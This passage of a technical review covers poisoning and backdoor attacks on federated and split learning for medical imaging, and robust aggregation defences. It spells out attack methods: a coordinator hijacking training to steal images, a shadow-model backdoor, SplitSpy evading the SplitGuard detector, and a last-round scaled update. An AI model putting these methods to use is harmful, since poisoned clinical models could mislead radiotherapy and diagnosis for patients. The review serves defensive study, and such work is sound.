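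### What noise at one centre did to a synthetic CT model

The most informative medical experiment used data from real, separate institutions. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns a brain MRI into a synthetic CT scan. Radiotherapy planners use CT values to calculate doses, and a synthetic scan spares the patient a real CT scan. According to the paper, earlier work on poisoning in medical imaging covered classification and generating extra training images.

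The data came from 102 patients. Four centres, with 15, 14, 21 and 29 patients, trained the model together, and all four took part in each of the 20 rounds. A fifth centre, with 23 patients, provided only external test data. The researchers combined FedAvg with FedProx, which discourages each site's model from moving far from the shared model during local training.

In each attack, they corrupted the MRI and CT volumes of one training centre:

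poisoned volume = (1 − γ) × original volume + γ × noise

The noise was random, with the same mean and spread as the original volume. The noise levels were γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, described in the paper as 10%, 50% and 100% noise. At 100%, none of the patient's original volume remains. The 10% setting is milder than it may sound. The noise's variance scales with the square of γ, so noise makes up only about 1% of the variance in the mixed volume, compared with half at the 50% setting.

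The main result is the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the synthetic and real CT across all points in the image. It is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), where air is about −1,000 and water is 0. The table gives the error at the external centre, first with FedAvg and then with the median, which takes the middle value of each parameter instead of the average.

| Poisoned centre | Share of training patients | FedAvg, 10% noise | FedAvg, 50% | FedAvg, 100% | Median, 10% noise | Median, 50% | Median, 100% |
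|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 patients | 18% | 103.5 | 117.3 | 222.8 | 108.2 | 114.7 | 111.4 |
| 15 patients | 19% | 110.9 | 121.6 | 192.3 | 110.6 | 115.5 | 115.2 |
| 21 patients | 27% | 119.0 | 180.4 | 623.7 | 108.9 | 119.3 | 124.3 |
| 29 patients | 37% | 120.5 | 207.0 | 787.0 | 108.5 | 113.6 | 130.6 |

The clean reference runs had errors of 107.1 HU with FedAvg and 108.6 HU with the median.

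With FedAvg, complete noise at one of the two larger centres made the model unusable. The average error was 787 HU, which is most of the difference between air and water, and the synthetic scans no longer showed any anatomy. The other training centres also had large errors. When the centre with 21 patients was the poisoned one, errors at the other three rose from 87, 119 and 69 HU to 504, 842 and 683 HU.

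Raggio and colleagues attribute the greater harm from these two centres to their larger amounts of data. But the harm grew much faster than the data. Complete noise at the centre with 21 patients added 517 HU to the external error, compared with 85 HU at the centre with 15. The centres also had different scanners, so the amount of data may not be the whole explanation.

The median prevented most of this harm. At 50% and 100% noise, its error was lower than FedAvg's in all 32 comparisons, which covered every pairing of poisoned centre and test centre. When the largest centre sent 100% noise, the error at the centre with 21 patients was still 127 HU, about 30 HU above the clean runs. At the external centre, most of the remaining increases in error at 50% and 100% noise were statistically significant.

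Without an attack, using the median raised the error by only 1 to 5 HU at four of the five centres and lowered it by 10 HU at the fifth.

#### Was 10% noise really invisible?

At 10% noise, the median's advantage was less consistent. Raggio and colleagues conclude that noise this weak may be indistinguishable from heterogeneity between centres. Their centres differed in image resolution, MRI field strength (1.5 or 3 tesla) and CT tube voltage. An honest centre with a noisier scanner would train on images similar to the poisoned ones, so its update would presumably shift in much the same way.

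The results support this mainly for the two smaller centres. When one of them sent the weak poison, the external error changed by less than 4 HU in either direction, and FedAvg gave a lower error than the median in five of eight comparisons. When one of the larger centres sent it, the external error rose by 12 to 13 HU, and the median gave the lower error in all eight.

The conclusion is also based on the errors of finished models. The researchers did not test whether a coordinator could tell poisoned updates from clean ones.

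The paper reports a second set of results without poison, apparently from the same set-up, with an external error of 102.4 HU instead of 107.1. At the centre with 15 patients, the two errors were 92.9 and 87.0 HU. A difference of 5 HU therefore can't be confidently attributed to poison. About a fifth of patients were set aside for testing, so the two smallest centres also had only around three test patients each.

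A small error could still matter to patients, because in radiotherapy the dose is calculated directly from the CT values. Raggio and colleagues point out that routine checks mainly test whether the anatomy is plausible. A scan that looks right but is slightly too bright or too dark might pass. The researchers measured only image error, so the effect on dose is unknown.

### Backdoors at five simulated sites

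Unlike noise, which makes a model worse in general, a backdoor should leave it appearing to work normally. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) included a backdoor attack in a study of vision–language models, which learn from paired images and text. They started with CLIP, a general model pretrained on 400 million such pairs, then kept its image-processing part fixed and trained only the final part that assigns an image to a class.

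Five simulated sites trained for 50 rounds. The images came from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images, and showed organs on CT (11 classes), bowel tissue (9 classes) and kidney cells (8 classes). The researchers gave each site one dominant class to imitate differences between sites' data. They compared FedAvg with FedProx and with two methods that keep part of the model local. FedBN keeps certain layers that standardise the data, and FedPer keeps the final classifier.

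The table shows the range of results across the attack's weak, medium and strong settings. Accuracy is measured on ordinary images, before and after the attack.

| Images | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | FedAvg | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| Organs | FedProx | 76.1% | 60.7–65.3% | 41.0–50.2% |
| Organs | FedBN | 72.9% | 44.7–45.3% | 47.9–59.2% |
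| Organs | FedPer | 40.8% | 32.7–40.6% | 0% |
| Bowel tissue | FedAvg | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| Bowel tissue | FedProx | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 50.7–56.0% |
| Bowel tissue | FedBN | 72.9% | 37.3–41.5% | 49.1–65.8% |
| Bowel tissue | FedPer | 75.8% | 82.2–83.0% | 9.4–11.4% |
| Kidney cells | FedAvg | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| Kidney cells | FedProx | 46.0% | 43.5–45.0% | 99.8–100% |
| Kidney cells | FedBN | 41.7% | 41.2–41.9% | 97.0–99.7% |
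| Kidney cells | FedPer | 46.0% | 32.1% | 100% |

Fime and colleagues describe FedAvg as severely susceptible, citing attack success rates of nearly 100%. But these attacks also badly damaged the model. On bowel tissue, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 18.7%, a drop that any test on ordinary images would reveal.

It is also doubtful that the model learned a backdoor. On kidney cells, FedAvg and FedPer both ended with 32.07% accuracy at every attack strength. That would happen if both models had collapsed to predicting the same class for every image. If that class was the attacker's target, the attack success rate would be 100% with or without a trigger.

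The results are more worrying where the models stayed accurate. With FedProx, the model for bowel tissue was as accurate as before, but the attack worked on more than half of the images with the trigger. On kidney cells, the models trained with FedProx and FedBN lost at most 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the attack worked almost every time. But these kidney models were right less than half the time even before the attack, so no hospital would have used them.

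The attack failed with FedPer on two of the three datasets. It never worked on organs, and on bowel tissue it succeeded in 9% to 11% of cases, about what guessing among nine classes would give. These failures fit the design. The backdoor had no obvious way to spread, because the sites shared no trained classifier and the rest of the network was fixed. The 100% success rate on kidney cells therefore seems more likely to come from a collapsed model than from a backdoor that spread between sites.

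The paper also doesn't describe the trigger or report what share of images carried it. FedPer's accuracy on bowel tissue rose by about 7 points after the attack, which suggests that the runs with and without the attack differed in something besides the poisoning.

The sites were also artificial. Each had one dominant class, which is a crude imitation of how hospitals differ. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, point out that most datasets in this field were not made for federated learning, so researchers have to divide them up, and how they do so affects the results. They add that simple, balanced sets such as handwritten digits can make methods look better than they would on harder images, and that the digits are highly sensitive to mislabelled sites. MedMNIST may have similar weaknesses.

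### Small changes in the right places

Attackers may need to alter only a small part of an image. Kumar, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification*, designed an attack that alters only the regions a model relies on. It finds these regions using attention maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the model's answer. In a chest X-ray, for example, it might change only a patch of lung.

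The attack also tracks how likely a detection method would be to notice it and adjusts the amount of distortion accordingly. Kumar and colleagues tested it on three public datasets: chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, slides of lymph node tissue and photographs of skin lesions.

They report "44.49% less test accuracy" with a distortion budget of 24%, and lower visibility than other attacks. The budget is their own measure of how much the attack distorts the images. The abstract doesn't make clear whether accuracy fell by 44 percentage points or by 44% of its former value, or whether the comparison is with clean training or with the other attacks. A loss of either size would be obvious in an ordinary accuracy test, even if the updates looked normal during training.

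### Does averaging dilute weak poison?

There is good evidence that averaging weakens some attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that it cancelled most of the effect of plain data poisoning, and that the backdoor soon disappeared from the shared model. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade over the training rounds, and calls model replacement less realistic. In the synthetic CT study, 10% noise from the two smaller centres had a small effect, which is consistent with these findings.

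Averaging gives less protection when only a few hospitals take part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that plain data poisoning became much weaker as the number of participants per round grew, but they averaged 10 or 100 participants, and a hospital consortium may have only four or five. The centres in the synthetic CT study each held between 18% and 37% of the training patients, and at those weights strong noise from any one of them did serious harm under FedAvg. Hospital E has a weight of 8%, less than half that of the smallest of those centres, so we can't tell from the study how much damage E could do.

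Dilution probably also depends on what the poisoned data trains the model to do. FedAvg roughly minimizes the average error across all the hospitals' cases. When E flips the labels on pneumonia, the other hospitals' correct labels contradict the flipped ones and usually outweigh them. When E plants a backdoor, the other hospitals have no images with the trigger, so their data doesn't directly contradict it. Their updates may still weaken the backdoor as a side effect, which would explain why it fades gradually after a single attack. But E can renew it in every round.

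Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that backdoors fade, in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*. They call the process absorption and use it as part of a defence. In their system, a model owner hands each training step to one outside trainer, chosen at random. An attacker needs a certain number of malicious steps to plant a backdoor, and a long enough run of honest steps removes it. They prove that the attacker's chance of success falls towards zero over time, and in their experiments checking 10% of the steps was enough.

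The result doesn't carry over to FedAvg among hospitals. Absorption provides only part of the protection, and the rest comes from the checks and from choosing malicious trainers less often. The system also trains in sequence, so honest trainers often get several steps in a row. If one trainer in five were malicious and all had equal chances, the attacker would be chosen for three given steps in a row 0.8% of the time. But in a federation where all five hospitals take part in every round, a persistent attacker contributes to every round.

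Seddik and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know when training will end. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew could poison only the last steps, leaving no time for absorption. Hospitals often know, because they agree on a training plan in advance. The synthetic CT model, for example, trained for exactly 20 rounds, and the researchers used the model from the last round. Under such a plan, hospital E could send honest updates for 19 rounds and a scaled one in the twentieth, when the other hospitals' updates nearly cancel and no later round will dilute its own.

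## What new routes of attack does split learning open?

In federated learning, every hospital receives the whole model each round and can test it on its own patients. Split learning prevents this because the coordinator keeps part of the model. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a robust way to verify the training process among the method's limitations.

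The hospital updates its layers using ∂L/∂a, the gradient at the cut, which the coordinator sends. If the coordinator replaces the agreed loss L with another, the hospital's software reports no error and trains the layers for the coordinator's purpose.

A dishonest hospital can also send false activations, and where hospitals take turns training, it can pass corrupted layers directly to the next one.

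### Hijacked training

The best-known abuse of the returned gradients is feature-space hijacking, which Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Focusing on Pinocchio’s Nose*. Its aim is to steal patient images. The malicious coordinator needs public images of the same general kind as the hospital's. It uses them to train an encoder, which turns an image into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into the image. It also trains a discriminator, D, to tell the encoder's codes from the hospital's activations f(x). It then sends the hospital gradients of this loss:

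L = log(1 − D(f(x)))

The loss falls as D assigns a higher probability that the hospital's activations came from the encoder. Training therefore makes the hospital's layers produce activations like the encoder's, and the coordinator can run them through its decoder to recover the images.

This is also an integrity failure, because the diagnosis y is not in the formula. The hospital's layers are learning to encode images and its labels have no effect, although the hospital believes it is helping to train a classifier. In the label-sharing variant, the hospital doesn't see the predictions during training, so it would have only the coordinator's word that the model was improving.

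### Backdoors planted by the coordinator

A coordinator never sees the site's images, so it can't add a backdoor trigger to them. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two workarounds, one using a surrogate for the site's layers and the other using an autoencoder, and found split learning highly resistant to both.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic Poisoning*, succeeded by adapting the hijack. Their coordinator uses a few hundred or a few thousand images of its own to build a "shadow model", a stand-in for the hospitals' layers that it can train freely. The attack has three stages.

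1. **Steal.** The hospitals and the coordinator train normally. After each hospital's turn, the coordinator holds its own layers fixed and trains the shadow model to work with them. Some of its images carry a white square and the attacker's chosen label. A small extra network learns to separate these images from the rest, which makes the shadow model more sensitive to the square.
2. **Finetune.** The coordinator trains the shadow model and its own layers together, without the hospitals.
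3. **Implant.** The coordinator resumes training with the hospitals. Some of the gradients it returns push their activations to resemble the shadow model's, as in the hijack. Others come from the ordinary classification error and keep the model accurate.

The hospitals' layers acquire the shadow model's response to the white square, although no hospital has an image that contains one.

Yu and colleagues tested the attack with ten simulated sites and ResNet-18, a standard image network. They cut the network either before or after its first block of layers. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images without and with the attack, then the attack success rate.

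| Images | Early cut: accuracy | Early cut: attack success | Later cut: accuracy | Later cut: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.3% → 95.8% | 88.5% | 99.1% → 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 93.2% → 89.9% | 95.5% | 92.6% → 87.5% | 97.4% |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 95.7% → 91.6% | 86.8% | 93.9% → 88.2% | 91.8% |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 58.4% → 52.8% | 89.5% | 56.1% → 51.4% | 91.2% |

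The attack lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. A consortium might notice the drop if it knew what accuracy to expect, but otherwise it could easily attribute the drop to differences between hospitals.

The backdoor worked better with the later cut, when the sites held more layers. Yu and colleagues think the extra layers gave the sites' part of the model more room to encode the trigger. Giving sites fewer layers to limit the backdoor conflicts with privacy, because a coordinator can reconstruct images more easily when a site holds very few.

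The experiment favored the attacker because the coordinator's images came from the same collection as the sites' images. Public X-rays taken on other scanners might produce a worse shadow model, although a hospital acting as coordinator would have suitable images. The attack also became less stable when the sites' data differed.

As designed, the attack needs a coordinator that receives the labels, but *Dullahan* (2024) presents a backdoor for split learning in which the labels stay at the hospital. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, describe an attack in which the coordinator inserts the trigger into its own layers after training, without altering any gradient or training data. This matters most if the coordinator keeps running its half of the model once hospitals use the model on patients, because it could then change that half after the hospitals had tested and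 accepted the model.

### Can a hospital tell that the gradients are wrong?

*SplitGuard* (2021), the first effective defence against hijacking, lets the hospital detect a hijacking coordinator by occasionally sending it a batch with deliberately false labels. An honest coordinator trains the model to predict the labels, so false ones produce gradients of a different size and direction. A hijacker's loss doesn't depend on the labels, so its gradients hardly change.

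The hospital collects the gradients from mislabelled batches, F, and from ordinary batches, R, and splits R at random into R₁ and R₂. It then calculates:

s = [θ(F, R) × d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) × d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)]

Here d is the difference in average size between two groups of gradients, and θ is the angle between their sums. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With the usual settings, the final score is sigmoid(5s)², which lies between 0 and 1. If false labels make no more difference than chance, s is near 0 and the score is about 0.25. If s is 1, the score is 0.99.

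SplitGuard adds a little label poisoning to every run with an honest coordinator. The hospital can throw away the gradients from its false labels, but the coordinator doesn't know which labels are false, so it trains its own layers on all of them.

Fu and colleagues also found a way to evade it, which they call SplitSpy. The coordinator trains a separate, honest classifier and uses it to predict each label the hospital sends. The cases it predicts worst are probably the hospital's traps. Once the classifier is more than 30% accurate, the coordinator returns honest gradients for the worst-predicted 10% of cases and hijacking gradients for the rest. On three image datasets, SplitSpy's scores were in the same range as an honest coordinator's, and it recovered images about as well as the original attack.

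#### Checking gradients without a trap

The replacement that Fu and colleagues propose, Gradients Scrutinizer, leaves the training data alone. The hospital sorts the gradients it receives by the labels of the cases they belong to. In honest training, two cases with the same diagnosis tend to produce more similar gradients than two cases with different diagnoses. In hijacked training, the diagnosis makes no difference. The check combines three measures:

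- the gap between the average similarity of same-label pairs and that of different-label pairs
- how much the two ranges of similarity overlap
- how erratically the averages move from step to step, because hijacked training tends to be less stable

The check starts at step 50 and uses ten steps to decide. On all four image datasets, it caught the original hijack at step 59, the earliest possible step, before the coordinator could recover anything recognisable. It also caught SplitSpy.

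Fu and colleagues then attacked their own check in four ways, and it detected all four attacks. They mixed hijacking gradients with 80% honest ones, alternated ten honest steps with ten hijacked ones, and tried two methods of making the hijacker's loss depend on the labels.

The check may work less well on hospital data. The main tests used batches of 64, and performance declined with batches of 16, though the check still worked. Suppose a batch of 32 chest X-rays includes 3 with pneumonia and 29 that are normal. The same-label pairs would be 406 pairs of normal X-rays and only 3 pairs with pneumonia, so the same-label average would almost entirely reflect the normal X-rays. If each X-ray can have several findings, the hospital must also decide what counts as the same label.

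It is also unclear whether either defence would catch the backdoor attack of Yu and colleagues, who cite both defences but did not test against them. The attack begins with many passes of honest training, so a hospital that checked only the first hundred steps would miss it. Continuous checking might catch it, because some gradients in the implant stage depend on the labels, as they did in the mixing attack that Gradients Scrutinizer caught. But no check on gradients can detect a trigger that the coordinator adds to its own layers afterwards.

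### What can a malicious hospital corrupt?

Research on dishonest sites in SplitFed began with false labels. Khan and Michalas report that a 2022 study by Gajbhiye and colleagues found that flipping labels at random reduced accuracy more than flipping aimed at one class. In 2023, Ismail and Shukla analyzed data poisoning in SplitFed.

*HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) covers four routes: a malicious site can corrupt its labels, its images, the activations it sends, or the parameters of its layers before averaging. Xie and Lyu simulated ten sites that sent their labels to the coordinator, and two of the ten were malicious. The table shows the resulting model's accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing would give about 10%.

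| What the malicious sites corrupted | FedAvg, no defence | Median | HealSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9% | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Labels | 79.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Images | 10.1% | 46.4% | 96.9% |
| Activations | 96.9% | 68.6% | 96.8% |
| Layers | 44.7% | 62.9% | 96.0% |
| Images and activations | 9.2% | 11.5% | 93.9% |
| Labels and activations | 64.8% | 59.9% | 93.9% |
| Layers and activations | 68.2% | 46.6% | 92.4% |

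The attacks probably differed in strength, so the table doesn't show which route is the most dangerous. Corrupting only the activations did no harm without a defence, but adding the median as a defence made the model much worse. Corrupting only the layers did more damage than corrupting both the layers and the activations, but the layers-only results varied by about 20 points between runs.

Xie and Lyu propose a defence called HealSplit, which runs at the coordinator and works on individual cases. It links each case's activations to those of the most similar cases. In the experiments, poisoned cases formed tight clusters with few links to the rest. HealSplit flags cases with this pattern and replaces their activations with synthetic ones from a generator trained on the unflagged cases. Another network checks that each replacement fits its label.

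An honest hospital might also produce a tight, isolated cluster, for instance if it had the only old scanner in the group. HealSplit could then replace real patient data with synthetic data, removing the cases most needed to train the model. When Xie and Lyu gave the sites increasingly different mixes of digits, accuracy stayed above 85%. That is encouraging, but the test doesn't show how HealSplit would handle data from a different scanner.

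HealSplit also presents an attack against its own defence, in which the malicious sites adjust their activations until the pattern of links looks normal. The attack noticeably reduced accuracy, but HealSplit still did better than the strongest competing defence.

Their experiments included one medical dataset, HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs. When two of the ten sites corrupted both images and activations, the defended model was 72.3% accurate. About two thirds of the photographs show ordinary moles, so a model that always answered "mole" would be right about 67% of the time. The defended model may therefore have learned little about the cancers.

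### Altered activations when institutions hold different data

Activations give attackers a more precise route when institutions hold different data on the same patients and the coordinator, which has the labels, joins their activations. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in this arrangement with four sites, one of them malicious.

In one of these attacks, called VILLAIN, the malicious site first works out which cases belong to the class it wants the model to predict. It then adds a fixed pattern to the activations it sends for those cases, and the coordinator's layers learn to associate the pattern with that class. Later, the site can add the pattern to any patient's activations to make the model predict that class. Inspecting the site's images or records would not reveal the attack.

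With 1% of the activations poisoned and no defence, the success rate ranged from 43% to 94% across five attacks and four collections of everyday images. Robust aggregation rules from federated learning helped only partly. Against the VILLAIN attack on CIFAR-10, for example, they reduced the success rate from 76% to 57% or 48%, depending on the rule.

Dou and colleagues' defence, SecureSplit, reduced it to 6%, and to 2–9% across all the attacks and datasets. The coordinator processes each batch as follows.

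1. It compresses the joined activations for each case to two numbers, in a way that keeps similar cases close together.
2. It expands them again with a formula that exaggerates the remaining differences.
3. It finds the median of all the cases and the smallest radius, R, around it that contains at least half of them.
4. It enlarges the radius and drops every case outside it.

The enlarged radius is:

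R × (1 + 1 / (1.5 + σ))

Here σ measures how much the cases vary. The radius grows by up to 67% when they barely vary, but by only 15% when σ is 5, on the assumption that poisoned cases increase the variation.

SecureSplit relies on most cases being clean, and it still worked when three of eight sites were malicious. An attacker who knew the defence and tuned the pattern to stay inside the radius succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 97% without a defence.

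Three problems limit SecureSplit's use in hospitals. The coordinator processed 5,000 cases per batch, half of all the cases the five invented hospitals hold, and a batch of 32 would give a much less reliable estimate of what is normal. The filter works on joined activations, so it can remove a suspicious patient without showing which institution altered the data. It might also remove a patient with a rare but genuine combination of findings that falls outside the radius.

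### Who is to blame when hospitals train in turn?

When hospitals pass their layers from one to the next, each starts from the layers it receives, so a malicious hospital avoids the averaging that weakens attacks on federated learning. Hospital E needed a multiplier of 12.5 to replace a federated model in one round, but it needs none to replace the layers it passes on.

Finding the source of a fault is also harder. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeSplit* that the coordinator can't compare the hospitals' models directly, because each hospital starts training from a different version of the model. Two hospitals with identical data would still produce different models. If one hospital poisons the model, the honest hospitals after it train from the poisoned version, so a suspicious model at hospital D may be hospital C's fault.

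When poisoning is discovered late, honest hospitals have to repeat their training. Suppose the five invented hospitals train in order from A to E, with batches of 32, and the coordinator discovers at the end of the pass that C poisoned the model. The coordinator must go back to the version that B left, and D and E must repeat 63 batches. If A poisoned the model, the other four hospitals must repeat 189 batches.

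Rieger and colleagues therefore check the model after every turn with a defence called SafeSplit. It runs at the coordinator, which holds the middle layers in the U-shaped variant, and measures how much each hospital's turn changed those layers and how far it rotated their parameters. If the latest version looks poisoned, the coordinator goes back through earlier versions until it finds one that looks clean, and the next hospital starts from that version. The method assumes that fewer than half of the hospitals are malicious. It doesn't expel a suspected hospital, because the suspicion may be wrong.

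Dou and colleagues tested SafeSplit against their own method, SecureSplit, in this variant, with two malicious sites out of ten. Backdoors succeeded 72% to 94% of the time with no defence, 15% to 32% with SafeSplit and 4% to 8% with SecureSplit. An independent test would be more convincing.

#### Making each hospital prove that it ran the check

Each hospital can instead check its own layers and prove that it did so. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers in it. Each hospital receives the three most recent acceptable versions of the sites' layers, trains a fourth, and scores all four for signs of a backdoor. The score measures broad, smooth changes across the parameters, which tend to be large when a model has to unlearn correct answers. The hospital drops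 the version with the worst score and recommends the best one to the next hospital. It sends the proof to both that hospital and the coordinator, so that one dishonest hospital can't cover for another.

In the main test, two of ten sites were malicious and had poisoned 75% of their training data. On CIFAR-10, ZORRO reduced the backdoor's success rate from 93% to 4% while accuracy stayed within 2 points of clean training. The sites held only about 0.1% of the parameters in this network, so a site doesn't need a large part of the model to plant a backdoor.

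On handwritten digits, the attack's average success rate was still 37%. Sheybani and colleagues attribute this to one of the three runs. They say ZORRO removed every poisoned version in that run too, and that the clean model probably happened to respond to the trigger with the attacker's label.

A failed proof identifies one hospital with near certainty, which no other defence described here can do. But a valid proof shows only that the hospital ran the check correctly. The hospital's data could still be unsound, and a poisoned version with a good score would pass. The design also assumes that the coordinator doesn't collude with a malicious site and that the run starts from at least one clean model.

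SafeSplit and ZORRO are both defenses against backdoors. A faulty data export might not change the parameters in the same way, so a consortium should not rely on either one to catch accidental errors.

### How exposed is a hospital in each variant?

The table compares the three main variants when all hospitals hold the same kind of data. The comparison is based on how each variant works, because no experiment has compared them under the same attack.

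| | Label-sharing, in turn | U-shaped, in turn | SplitFed with shared labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a dishonest coordinator can do | Hijack training; plant a backdoor through the gradients or in its own layers | The same in principle, but it must do without the labels or infer them | The same as with label-sharing; the second server can also alter the averaged layers |
| What a dishonest hospital can corrupt | Its images, labels and activations, and the layers it passes on | All of these, plus the loss, the final layers and the gradients it sends to the coordinator | Its images, labels and activations, and its layers before averaging |
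| What dilutes a hospital's corrupted layers | Nothing until the next hospital trains | Nothing until the next hospital trains | Averaging, weighted by cases |
| What the coordinator can check | Activations against labels | Activations and its own layers, without labels | Activations against labels, for sites that started from the same layers |
| What a hospital can check | Gradients against its own labels | The same, plus the model's predictions on its own cases | Gradients against its own labels |

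A hospital that mainly distrusts the other hospitals seems best off with SplitFed. Averaging limits each hospital's effect on the shared layers, and their common starting point makes a bad contribution easier to trace. The U-shaped variant offers the least protection against other hospitals. Rieger and colleagues note that a malicious site there can manipulate the loss as it likes, and the coordinator has no labels to detect this.

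A hospital that mainly distrusts the coordinator may prefer the U-shaped variant, because the hospital calculates the predictions itself and can see whether they improve. Under a crude hijack, the predictions would stay poor, but a coordinator that also trained an honest model, as in SplitSpy, might still be able to return convincing values.

Rieger and colleagues, like Sheybani and colleagues, trust the server more than the sites because they assume the sites are anonymous phones with no reputation to lose. Hospitals have reputations to lose, so this argument gives a consortium little reason to trust its coordinator more than its members.

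There is very little medical evidence for these attacks and defences. Among those with measured results, only HealSplit's tests used medical images, the skin lesion photographs divided among ten simulated sites. The other experiments used benchmark data such as digits, clothing, faces and everyday objects.

The position of the cut may matter as much as the variant. In the intensive-care model that Li and colleagues tested, each site held nearly all the parameters. If hospitals trained such a model in turn, the coordinator would have few layers to hide a backdoor in, but each hospital would pass almost the entire model to the next.

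## Can the coordinator reject bad updates without rejecting unusual hospitals?

The coordinator can't reliably distinguish bad updates from those of unusual hospitals by looking at the updates alone. It can limit or discard any update that differs greatly from the others, which stops crude attacks. But an honest hospital with unusual patients also sends an unusual update, so the same rule limits or discards that update too.

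Suppose five hospitals with equal weights are training a model with one parameter. Four send updates of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and an intruder at the fifth sends −5. The plain average is −0.92, so one hospital has reversed the direction of training for everyone. The median is 0.10, close to the honest hospitals' average of 0.105.

Now suppose the fifth is an honest children's hospital. The model makes large errors on children's scans, so the hospital sends 0.45. The median is 0.11, as it would be if the hospital had sent 0.12 or 45, so the model learns almost nothing about how large a correction children's scans need. The plain average, 0.174, would have kept some of that information.

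### How the rules work

In papers on robust aggregation, a participant is "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. In the formulas below, uᵢ is hospital i's update, ‖uᵢ‖ is its size (the square root of the sum of its squared values), n is the number of hospitals, and f is the number of Byzantine hospitals the coordinator is meant to withstand.

Norm clipping shortens any update larger than a bound S and keeps its direction:

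clipped update = uᵢ × min(1, S / ‖uᵢ‖)

This prevents an attacker from replacing the model in one round. Hospital E in the invented federation, with a weight of 0.08, can still move the model by 0.08 × S in every round, or by up to 1.6 × S over 20 rounds if it pushes in the same direction each time.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value separately for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With f = 1, it drops −5 and 0.12 in the first example and gives 0.10. In the second, it drops 0.09 and 0.45 and gives 0.11.

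Krum compares whole updates. It gives each one a score, adding up the squared distances to its closest neighbours:

score(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ

The coordinator applies only the update with the lowest score. In the example, each score covers two neighbours. The updates 0.10 and 0.11 tie for the lowest score at 0.0002, while 0.45 scores 0.22 and −5 scores 52. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages the n − f updates with the lowest scores. Bulyan combines Krum's selection with trimming.

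The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping starts from a reference point v, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each update can pull away from it:

new v = v + Σ αᵢ × (uᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖uᵢ − v‖)

Here αᵢ is the hospital's weight and τ is the limit.

A coordinator with some sound data of its own can compare each update with one computed from that data, g. FLTrust, a well-known method of this kind, uses the angle between them:

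trust in hospital i = max(0, cos(uᵢ, g))

The cosine is 1 when the updates point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) also relies on trusted data. Its method needs only an honest coordinator and one honest site, and the coordinator doesn't have to guess the number of attackers.

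The table applies these rules to the two examples. Clipping uses a bound of 0.20, and centred clipping takes one step from 0.10 with a limit of 0.05.

| Rule | Intruder sends −5 | Children's hospital sends 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.916 | 0.174 |
| Norm clipping | 0.044 | 0.124 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 0.10 or 0.11 | 0.10 or 0.11 |
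| Centred clipping | 0.094 | 0.114 |
| Trusted reference (positive) | 0.105 | 0.174 |

The trusted reference does best here because an update to a single parameter can point in only two directions. With millions of parameters, a children's hospital's update might well point away from a reference based on adults. Checking direction alone is also not enough, because an intruder who sent +5 would receive full trust.

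The coordinator can also keep a reputation score for each hospital across rounds. FedSecure-Chain, the system presented in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, uses a penalty of 0.10 for suspicious behaviour and a reward of 0.05 for good behaviour. If the system simply adds these up, an honest hospital that the filter wrongly flags in more than a third of rounds will lose reputation over time.

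All of these rules work on individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the coordinator.

### How many hospitals does a rule need?

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) checks which rules remain valid in groups as small as real medical federations. The table gives the minimum number of hospitals for each rule.

| Rule | Condition | To withstand one bad hospital | To withstand two |
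|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 7 | 11 |

A federation of four hospitals can't use Krum, because Krum would score each update by its distance to only one other update, and any two that happened to be close together would get the best scores. The four centres in the synthetic CT study by Raggio and colleagues could use the median instead, which prevented most of the harm from strong noise. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean is the same as the median, because both average the two middle values.

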